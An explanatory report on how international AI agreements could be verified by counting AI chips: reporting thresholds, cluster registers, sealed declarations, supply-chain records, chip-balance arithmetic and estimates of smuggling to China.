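# Verifying large concentrations of AI chips: declarations, inspections and the search for undeclared data centres

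## What is to be verified and why AI chips can be counted

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. Most proposals for verifying agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) start with the hardware. Developers train the most capable AI models on very large numbers of specialised processors (AI chips), so a government that can locate these chips knows where such training could happen. Under these proposals, which have not yet been implemented, each state would declare its AI chips and the sites that house them, and a foreign government or an international body would check the declaration.

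### Chips, clusters and two units

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for training or running large AI models. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend series. Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip performs a huge number of these at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor handles a few streams of varied instructions quickly.

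A cluster is a set of AI chips with network connections that let them work on one task. A data centre is the facility that houses the chips and supplies power and cooling. The difference matters for verification because one building can hold several clusters, and its owner might report only some of them. A cluster can also span several locations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written largely at the American think tank RAND, treats chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them.

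A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is its FLOP per second. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Inspectors can use this unit to add up the capacity of chips of different makes and generations.

An example shows how the two fit together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic common in training. Suppose it achieves half of that in practice. The run then takes

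$$\frac{4 \times 10^{24}}{0.5 \times 10^{15}} = 8 \times 10^{9} \text{ chip-seconds},$$

or about 93,000 days of work for one chip. A thousand H100s would finish in three months. So would 500 chips of twice the speed, since they also amount to 1,000 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s would need almost sixteen years.

### Why hardware can be counted

Counting chips is useful mainly because a small group of them is too slow for the largest training runs. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, reports that the computing power used to train frontier models, the most advanced of their day, has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Those twenty doublings amount to an increase of about a millionfold. By early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues, frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips.

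Large numbers of AI chips are hard to buy discreetly. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. At that price, a hundred thousand would cost about $3 billion. A handful of companies design AI chips and even fewer can manufacture them, so most of the world's supply passes through a few factories. Once installed, each chip draws several hundred watts, nearly all of which becomes heat, so a large cluster needs an industrial-scale grid connection and cooling plant.

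The other ingredients of AI are much harder to track than chips. Training data and algorithms fit on storage devices that a person can carry. Electricity is measurable, but steelworks and cities use it too. Baker and colleagues choose chips because they have a large physical footprint and a fairly narrow range of other uses, so an inspecting side can account for them with less intrusion into the rest of the economy.

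Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend monitoring both data centres and chips, but expect more from tracking the chips. Large data centres are easy to spot today because nobody has a reason to hide them. A state that had signed a ban on large training runs and meant to break it would have a reason. It could split a run across several linked sites of, say, 5,000 chips each, a technique known as distributed training. Each site would be harder to spot than a single giant one, but the chips would still have to come from the same few factories.

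These advantages will shrink. Manufacturers make more and faster chips each year, and better algorithms get more from each operation, so a forbidden model becomes cheaper to train over time. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on computing power or capability is likely to hold indefinitely. They expect verification to reveal the newest capabilities before they spread and to give time to prepare defences.

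### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues adapted for AI a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. An inspecting side has to establish both that the *declared* uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and that there are no *undeclared* uses. Together, these would show that all large-scale use complies. Each part is then divided in two, because a state could cheat on it in two ways.

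| Subgoal | What the inspecting side has to establish | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The declared computation took place as described | A developer reports training one model and trains another |
| 1B | The declared models, data and code obey the rules | A developer openly reports a model that lacks a required approval |
| 2A | The declaration covers all large uses of the declared clusters | A secret training run on a cluster that inspectors know about |
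| 2B | The declaration covers all large clusters | A hidden data centre, or a large number of scattered chips under one owner |

The division between known and unknown sites would matter more to inspectors. At a declared site, they have an address and, under most proposals, a right to enter. The site may still hold more or fewer chips than the state reported, or the chips may be used for something other than what was reported. Inspectors must first find an undeclared site from outside, possibly while a capable government tries to hide it. The table does not divide cases exactly this way. It puts a hall of unreported chips inside a known data centre under 2B, together with a secret site in a remote province, although an inspector already at the data centre might find the hall easily.

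Sorting the problem this way exposes the weak points of a scheme. A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to get it caught. The chance of detecting a violation is then roughly

$$p \approx \min(p_{1A},\, p_{1B},\, p_{2A},\, p_{2B}).$$

If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared clusters but only 30% of hidden clusters, the scheme's overall detection rate is about 30%, because a violator would choose to hide a cluster. Better cameras at the declared sites would not raise that rate.

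Baker and colleagues attach two qualifications to this rule. First, a state may choose a riskier way to cheat because it costs less. A secret data centre is slow and expensive to build, while a secret run on an existing cluster needs no construction. Second, a state could commit several small violations, each below the limit, that add up to a large one. To guard against this, they propose a margin of safety, such as setting the limit for each subgoal at half the limit for the whole. The framework is a logical argument that they checked in 18 interviews with experts, and no government has yet used it to run an inspection.

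Verification ends with the detection of violations. The IAEA mostly refers apparent violations to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council, and leaves the penalties to them. Baker and colleagues assume that detection and enforcement would be separate for AI too.

### Who has proposed this, and for what

This literature is recent. Shavit published an early proposal in 2023, and Baker and colleagues draw on it for the kinds of rules that such checks could enforce. Neither Shavit's proposal nor theirs would detect small-scale computing. Wasil and colleagues in 2024 and Harack and colleagues in 2025 published broad studies of the available methods.

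Scher and Thiergart wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that considers superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) a threat to human survival. They asked in effect how the United States and China could verify an agreement between them, and worked through three goals: locating the chips, confirming that known chips are not engaged in a large training run, and confirming that a test of an AI model was run on the right model. Most of the methods they reviewed need years of research first. The exception is locating chips, because inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras straight away if governments let them in.

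The proposals share that starting point but have very different aims. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit large training runs, restrict research on better algorithms, and allow no concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for this does not exist.

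A typical rule in Baker and colleagues' paper would require a developer to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction, before releasing it widely. Their methods could also help verify a halt, though they don't have one in mind. The checks apply to thousands of chips working for months, but Baker and colleagues suggest that a limit in the hundreds of thousands might be more practical.

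The most recent large proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (subtitled "Plan A"), lies somewhere in between. It describes a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who announced it in July, say it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

The difficulty of counting chips depends on the smallest cluster that inspectors must rule out. Sixteen H100s usually fit in two servers, while a cluster of 100,000 fills a large industrial site. Inspectors who must rule out the smaller cluster have to search far more places than those concerned only with the larger one, and evidence that a method can find the large site is very weak evidence that it can find the two servers.

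In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, one of Friedman's objections to Plan A is that it calls for declarations and retrofitted monitoring equipment covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power even though, by its own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist. Friedman also doubts that verification can ever replace trust, because each party still has to trust the first declaration, the monitoring devices, the inspectors, and the other side not to use inspections for spying. This seems right, and it is a reason to want several independent sources for the same count. It is a weaker argument against counting at all, because a state with no verification has to take even more on trust.

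A more basic objection is that chips may be the wrong thing to watch. In the online discussion of Plan A that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, so limits on giant clusters would only buy time. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress itself depends on large-scale computing, so limiting chips would slow that progress too. A third pointed out that Plan A also includes measures against algorithmic progress. Publicly available information does not settle the question. MIRI's draft restricts research directly to address this danger, but that creates a different verification problem, because research ideas don't leave the heat emissions and purchase records that can reveal a data centre.

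### What exists today

As of early December 2026, no known agreement obliges a state to declare its AI chips, and no international inspectorate counts them. After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither commitment, as reported, requires anyone to declare chips or open a data centre to inspection.

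In September, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission want mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. Two months earlier, China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) had announced a new organisation for AI. Such a body might one day send out inspectors, but its members would first have to agree to let them in.

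Export control is the closest existing practice to verification. The US government restricts which AI chips companies may sell to which countries, and the officials who enforce these rules need to know some of the same things as arms inspectors, such as who bought the chips and where they are now. In November 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could obtain under licence was the H200, which AsiaOne describes as second-tier. That month the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to include chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

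But the seller imposes export controls, and they don't oblige the buyer's government to declare its chips or let anyone in to count them. The method also works only for chips that the state imposing the controls can block or license. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it is trying to build up its own chip industry. Chips made in China for Chinese data centres never appear in American licence files, so the more China succeeds, the less useful those files are for estimating how many chips it has.

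## Deciding what must be reported and writing the declaration

Before states can declare their AI chips, they have to agree on a reporting threshold, the size above which an owner must report a cluster. A high threshold could allow a forbidden training run on chips that nobody had to report, while a low one makes universities and small companies register their servers. Proposals range from 16 to about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

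### Three thresholds in one unit

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, has the lowest threshold. It would require states to report any set of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, if they work on tasks together, or if their servers can exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Three servers in one building, with eight H100s each, would exceed the threshold.

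President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which is no longer in force, had a far higher threshold. Under its text in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, companies had to report any cluster in a single data centre with a fast internal network and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format common in training, so the threshold was

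$$\frac{10^{20}}{9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 101{,}000 \text{ H100-equivalents}.$$

The order did not specify a number format, though. In 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise, an H100 runs about twice as fast, and some 50,000 of them would have reached the threshold. A treaty would need to settle this kind of detail, as MIRI's draft does by defining the H100-equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic.

The scope that Baker and colleagues chose, thousands of high-end chips working for months, falls between these two. If the H100 counts as high-end, that means roughly 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, and several times more with newer chips. They did not tie the definition to a particular chip, because one year's industrial hardware may be a later year's consumer hardware. A much higher threshold might miss future models close to the frontier, while a much lower one would intrude on consumer hardware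 and require more precise methods, because checks that rely on random samples and estimates may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

American export officials once chose a threshold in the same range. According to Steptoe's *The diffusion rule is retired but AI remains in geopolitical crosshairs*, the diffusion rule would have let a buyer in most of the countries that trade with the United States order up to 1,700 H100-equivalents without a licence. The rule limited purchases and did not require anyone to declare a cluster, but it shows roughly how many chips officials were willing to let a buyer order without a case-by-case check.

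### The case for and against 16 chips

A threshold follows from three quantities: the size *C* of the training run that the agreement should prevent, the speed *r* that each chip achieves in practice, and the minimum time *T* that a secret run should take. The largest cluster that can safely go unreported is then

$$N = \frac{C}{r\,T}.$$

MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator would use 8-bit arithmetic and get half the theoretical speed out of each H100, so *r* is about 10^15 FLOP per second. (That is twice the speed in the DeepSeek-R1 example above, which used 16-bit arithmetic.) Sixteen chips would then reach the banned size in

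$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} = 6.25 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or about two years. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week. A cluster of 100,000 chips, just below the American threshold, would perform 10^24 FLOP in 10,000 seconds, which is under three hours. The executive order aimed at much larger runs, above 10^26 FLOP, and these would take the same cluster about 12 days.

One reader who commented on MIRI's draft online thought the 16-chip threshold was needlessly low. The largest training runs so far have used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and 16 H100s would take almost 2,000 years to complete one. The reader suggested setting the threshold so that a hidden cluster would take about 50 years to match today's largest runs, even if algorithms became ten times as efficient. With 16-bit arithmetic, the formula then gives a threshold of about 64 chips.

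Most of this disagreement is about *C*. MIRI would ban runs 500 times smaller than the largest ones to date. Applying the reader's 50-year standard to MIRI's ban would put the limit below one H100. A limit of 16 chips is rather lenient by that standard, since anyone willing to wait two years could complete a banned run on hardware that nobody had to report. Scher and colleagues accept this and call such a run only "somewhat impractical".

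Scher and colleagues set the ban so low because nobody can say in advance how much training produces a dangerous model, and because algorithms keep improving. In the estimate they use, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. At that rate, a threshold of 16 chips would have to fall below two within two years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. They also expect the threshold may have to drop to eight chips.

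The threshold hardly affects hobbyists, since few private individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, and a few old games consoles would not reach it. The argument against lowering it further is that small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and those of 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100, so their own threshold is well within the range where they doubt that a search would succeed.

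An agreement could handle this with two thresholds. Owners above the lower one would be legally required to report, and concealment would be a crime. The higher one would mark the size at which governments expect inspectors to detect cheating. There is a precedent for fitting obligations to what states can detect. Scher and colleagues point out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. The higher threshold could not be very high, however, since a state could split a large run among sites that each fall below it.

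### What the declaration would contain

The parties would first have to define an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart borrow the criteria of American export controls, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the maker markets it for data centres. US officials had to revise these criteria after the first version proved hard to apply to a changing market. MIRI's draft avoids a sharp line between AI chips and others by requiring owners to report any set of chips they could configure for AI if its total capacity exceeds the threshold. This closes some loopholes but also covers scientific computers that have nothing to do with AI.

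A rule that every large data centre must be declared would be simpler to define but would work worse in practice. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that over 80% of the electricity used by data centres in 2024 went to work other than AI. A threshold of, say, 5 megawatts would bring in hundreds or thousands of facilities. Most would contain no AI chips, and some run governments' classified networks.

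Under MIRI's draft, each state would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Scher and Thiergart would also record the owner, and update the entry whenever a chip is sold. A fuller declaration might look like this:

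| Item | What it lets an inspector check later |
|---|---|
| Location of the site and of each hall | Whether the facility exists, and whether a suspicious building elsewhere is missing from the list |
| Owner and operator | Whether the entry matches the seller's records, and whom to interview |
| Chip models and quantities | Whether the racks hold what the state reported, and whether the national total is plausible |
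| Serial numbers | Whether these are the declared chips, and whether the same chips appear at two sites |
| IT power and grid connection | Whether electricity use fits the number of chips |
| Network connections | Whether several small groups of chips could work as one cluster |
| Planned deliveries and transfers | Whether chips that arrive or leave were expected |
| Retired and broken chips | Whether the state destroyed them or kept them |

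Serial numbers are more important than their place in the table suggests, because they can reveal that a state has shown inspectors the same chips twice. Suppose a state has 10,000 chips but declares two sites with 10,000 each, perhaps to account for its large imports. If inspectors only count chips, the state could move one set between visits and pass both inspections. Inspectors who also read a random sample of serial numbers would find chips at the second site that they had already seen at the first.

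MIRI's register does not include electrical power, but it would be easy to add. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server. If a site declares 5,000 H100s but its computers use 12 megawatts, the extra power could be running thousands more. Ordinary servers use electricity too, so the difference alone would not prove that the site has undeclared chips, but it would help inspectors decide where to look first.

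Any movement of chips makes a register out of date, so MIRI's draft requires 14 days' notice of every transfer, domestic or international. The agreement's technical body would have to approve each transfer, and inspectors would have the chance to watch it. Broken chips count as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction. Otherwise, a state could remove broken chips from the register, repair them and use them in secret.

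### Registering the chips that already exist

New chips can go on the register as they leave the factory. The existing stock is the harder problem. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that there were already millions of AI chips, and they knew of no central system that tracked them. Scher and colleagues would register the largest clusters first:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Deadline | What happens to the chips |
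|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Under 28 hours | Day 1 | They usually stay in place, under monitoring |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 28 hours to 12 days | Day 10 | Not specified |
| 100 to 1,000 | 12 to 117 days | Day 100 | They move to a secured facility |
| 16 to 100 | 117 days to 2 years | Year 2 | They move to a secured facility |

The biggest clusters are the most urgent because they could complete a banned run fastest, and they are also the easiest to find. They also hold most of the chips, so Scher and colleagues project that a large majority of chips would be on the register early, even though most clusters would not. They assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold most of the total, fitted to data on known AI supercomputers, which exclude secret clusters.

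On Day 1, every owner of a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to report it to the national authorities. Domestic officials and foreign inspectors would go immediately to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips, while aircraft monitored for suspicious activity. By Day 10, officials would have worked through the sales networks of server makers and interviewed people who build and maintain data centres. By Day 100, they would have reached AI start-ups and research organisations. The last stage would cover clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

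Registering every cluster above 10,000 chips in a day would be impossible if the work began that day. The plan assumes that governments already know where their clusters above 1,000 chips are, and that companies have already installed some of the monitoring equipment. It also assumes that trained inspectors are available, though there are currently none.

The draft gives two different final deadlines. Its main text gives states 120 days to locate, list and consolidate all covered clusters, but the schedule allows two years for the smallest. Two years seems more realistic, because Scher and colleagues expect small clusters to be hard to find. However, they acknowledge that a staged process gives a state more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret sites. Their draft forbids owners to break up clusters to escape registration, but inspectors would have little means of detecting this during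 the first few months.

Moving the small clusters is meant to keep the number of sites manageable. An owner of 200 chips would send them to a larger, secured data centre and keep using them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. International inspectors would accompany all major transfers. The owner could keep the chips or sell them to the government, which might offer cheap electricity as an incentive. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price to destroy them. The US constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so the government could legally force consolidation but would have to compensate owners. At 2025 prices, 200 H100s cost about $6 million.

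AI chips are much easier to inspect when they are kept in fewer places. MIRI's draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, and it bars states from spreading their chips over too many places to monitor. It also discourages owners from keeping AI chips in the same facility as other computers. Scher and colleagues compare this with START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites so that observers could tell missiles from space rockets. They concede that separation may not be worth the trouble, because data centres commonly house both kinds of computer.

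### What governments already collect

The United States nearly had a national register of very large clusters. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of each one. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing powerful models, and in September it proposed a permanent rule.

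The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data centre. Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of clusters that they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months, and would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's follow-up questions. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. This is good evidence that reporting takes little work when the threshold is about 100,000 chips, but we can infer little from it about a threshold that would reach thousands of universities and small firms.

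The reports would also have been a poor basis for counting chips. A cluster's total computing power does not show how many chips it has or who made them, and the rule did not require serial numbers. The four topics it listed for the bureau's questions all concerned AI models, such as the results of safety tests and the protection of model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), although the bureau could have added others. But an American government that wanted to check such reports on site would already have some legal basis, because the Defense Production Act of 1950 authorises the president to inspect companies' records and premises and to take sworn testimony.

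The rule seems to have remained a proposal, and no final version is known. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as Quarles' *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI* reports. Another order that month, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review all regulations and other actions taken under the revoked order. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI laws, lists the rule only as a proposal.

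The European Union collects data on far smaller sites, but for a different purpose. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, which at 1.2 kilowatts per chip is enough for about 400 H100s. Operators report figures such as energy and water use every year. The directive does not require them to count AI chips, and it exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection. An inspecting side could use such reports as a list of addresses and a check on declared power, but it would still have to find out which sites hold AI chips.

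### A list of sites is also a list of targets

A rival could use a complete declaration to target missiles, cyberattacks and spying. The worry is concrete under MIRI's draft, which permits military action as a last resort against a state that tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in consolidating chips because they become easier to disable, which should deter violations. But that vulnerability may also give a government a reason to leave something off its declaration.

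Declaring the largest sites would reveal little that is secret. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably already locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Declarations would mostly add information about smaller sites and about the equipment inside the large ones. Military facilities are the most sensitive case. MIRI's draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners at these sites, while Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities.

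Arms control offers several models for sharing such lists without publishing them. START I included a classified agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their declared strategic arms. New START, in force from 2011, came closer to what a chip register would need, because the two sides updated a shared database every six months and each missile had its own identifier, which inspectors could compare with the entry. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a new member 30 days to make its first declaration, and an annex sets out how the international inspectorate must protect confidential information. Its members have declared 97 former production facilities.

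These exchanges worked between governments that distrusted each other, which is encouraging. However, data centres, unlike missile silos, are not built to survive an attack from an enemy who knows where they are. Most also belong to companies with trade secrets to protect. Exchanges can also stop, as happened when Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. The treaty's only permitted extension ran out in February 2026. If an exchange about AI chips stopped, the last list would soon be badly out of date, whereas a list of missile silos remains fairly accurate for years.

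States that are not ready to exchange full lists could disclose in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies begin with a registry of transfers of the most advanced chips, each with a unique identifier, and share only limited, aggregated information about data centres. Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path in which the United States and China start with limited declarations, move on to confidential annual disclosures that include the locations and capacities of data centres, and later accept binding limits. Aggregated figures avoid revealing potential targets, but they do not tell inspectors which sites to visit.

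A sealed declaration is a way to commit to the full list without revealing it. Baker and colleagues recommend making declarations through technologies that preserve confidentiality, and a standard cryptographic tool, the hash function, could do part of the job. It turns any text into a short fingerprint. For each site, the state writes an entry *x*, adds a long random number *s*, and hands over only the fingerprint

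$$h = H(x, s).$$

Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint *h* to the entry, and the state cannot later find a different entry with the same fingerprint. The random number stops a rival from guessing likely entries and testing them. If the inspecting side suspects a building, it asks the state for the matching entry. The state reveals the entry *x* and the random number *s*, and inspectors recompute the fingerprint. If the state has no entry to show, the site is undeclared. Inspectors could also pick fingerprints at random and visit the sites behind them, so the state would reveal its sites one at a time.

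The state would still have to disclose its total number of chips of each model from the start. Otherwise it could pad the list with entries for empty buildings and put chips in them later, and inspectors would have nothing to compare with the records of factories and sellers.

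## Checking declarations against chip production and sales

Inspectors can compare a state's declared total with the number of chips that the state ought to have. This comparison is the chip balance. If a state makes *P* chips and imports *M*, and has declared *D*, exported *X* and destroyed *R*, the number unaccounted for is

$$U = P + M - D - X - R.$$

Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for uranium and plutonium. If *U* is well above zero, either the state is hiding chips or some of the records are wrong, and *U* alone does not show which. A *U* well below zero is also suspicious, because the state has declared more chips than the records indicate it could have obtained.

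### Records along the supply chain

A chip factory, or fab, makes several dozen large processors at a time on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Other plants make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. A packaging plant joins working processors to the memory. Server makers build the finished chips into computers, which may pass through distributors and resellers before they reach the final buyer. Each step leaves records:

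| Step | Useful records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Making the processor | Wafers processed, share of processors that work | Fabs, such as those of TSMC, Samsung and SMIC |
| Making the memory | Stacks produced, and for which customer | Memory makers, such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Testing and packaging | Finished chips, serial numbers, rejects | Packaging plants and chip designers |
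| First sale | Orders, invoices, warranties | Chip designers, such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei |
| Server assembly | Which chips went into which server, and who bought it | Server makers, such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo |
| Distribution and resale | Invoices, shipping papers, customs entries | Distributors, resellers, carriers and customs offices |
| Installation | Equipment lists, repairs, disposals | Data centre owners and cloud companies |

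Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. National authorities would see all the records, and international inspectors could check samples. The researchers argue that even a classified government project has probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

Chips are easiest to trace at the factories that make them and at the companies that end up owning them, because there are few of the former and ownership is concentrated. According to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The sales in between are harder to trace. Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026) reports on testimony that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen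 Huang, gave to a US Senate committee in December 2026. He said Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which add other firms' components and supply the finished systems to data centres and cloud providers. Nvidia may therefore know which manufacturer bought its chips but not who bought the finished systems.

Customs data fill this gap only partly. The product codes in international trade statistics do not separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas, a website that analyses such statistics. An inspecting side would need the invoices behind the customs entries.

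Outsiders without access to company records have to estimate chip sales from public accounts. Nvidia does not consistently report sales by chip model, so Epoch AI estimates them from Nvidia's revenue, prices and comments to investors. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from computing products for data centres was $102.3 billion. That would be 3.41 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 3.30 million at $31,000. This difference of about 3% in the assumed price changes the count by 110,000 chips, which is more than Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold.

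### Why count chips instead of searching for buildings

One reason to start with the chips is that there are far fewer fabs to check than large data centres. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that fewer than 20 fabs were needed to make AI chips, whereas the world had about 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Many of those data centres had enough power to host a secret cluster among their ordinary computers.

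Searching for buildings also works badly against distributed training. Scher and Thiergart think a government could afford a training run split over 20 sites of 5,000 H100s each, even if it cost 30% more than a run at a single site. Each site would need 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and a navy's reactors can supply several times that. The sites would also become harder to find over time. The computing that chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after five years the same capacity would need only about 0.6 megawatts, but this would not affect any record of the chips' purchase.

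The argument assumes, however, that somebody monitors the chips from the factory onwards. Nobody did this for most of the chips that exist today, and a state that controls its own fabs can falsify the records at their source. Comparing declarations with production and sales records also shows only how many chips are missing, whereas a search for buildings can find where a data centre is. Scher and Thiergart think a focus on data centres may be enough when a government is regulating its own companies, but not when a foreign government may be hiding a project.

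### A worked balance

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of them were in operation, assuming that chips take three months to get from sale to use. (Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalent on 8-bit arithmetic, so it differs slightly from the unit in MIRI's draft for some chips.)

Suppose that every state honestly declared its working chips on the last day of 2025. Suppose also that 3% of all chips sold, or 600,000, had failed and that their owners had destroyed them. This failure rate is an assumption for the sake of the example. In millions of H100-equivalents, the world balance would be

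$$20.0 - 4.0 - 0.6 - 15.4 = 0,$$

where 4.0 is the chips on their way to users and 15.4 is the declared total. Imports and exports cancel out for the world as a whole. Small errors quickly upset this result:

| Error | Chips that appear to be missing (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| The estimate of sales is too high by 2% of the total | 400,000 |
| 5% of chips have failed instead of 3% | 400,000 |
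| Chips take two weeks longer than expected to enter use | About 700,000 |
| Owners have resold 2% of working chips and the buyers are not on the register | About 300,000 |

The third figure depends on the rate of sales. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total for five large suppliers. The five together shipped about 350,000 a week.

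If all four errors pointed the same way, 1.8 million H100-equivalents would appear to be missing. If the errors were independent, a typical combined error would be

$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.95 \text{ million},$$

or almost 5% of all chips sold. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would be lost in an error of this size. The whole 950,000, if someone could link them together, would match the largest training run to date in about six days.

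The same percentage error also represents more computing capacity as the stock of chips grows. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, total sales would have passed 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, and a 2% error would be more than 800,000 H100-equivalents.

Serial numbers would help more than better statistics. With a register of individual chips and a notice for each shipment, inspectors would no longer need to guess how long delivery takes. If an owner resold or threw away chips without reporting it, inspectors would have the chips' serial numbers and could question the last known holder of each. The balance would still depend on an accurate count at the factory and on the certificates of destruction that MIRI's draft requires.

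### Smuggling as a test of tracking without a register

Smuggling to China shows how hard it is to count chips without such a register. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and officials, journalists and researchers have tried to find out how many still get through. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would account for most of China's AI computing capacity.

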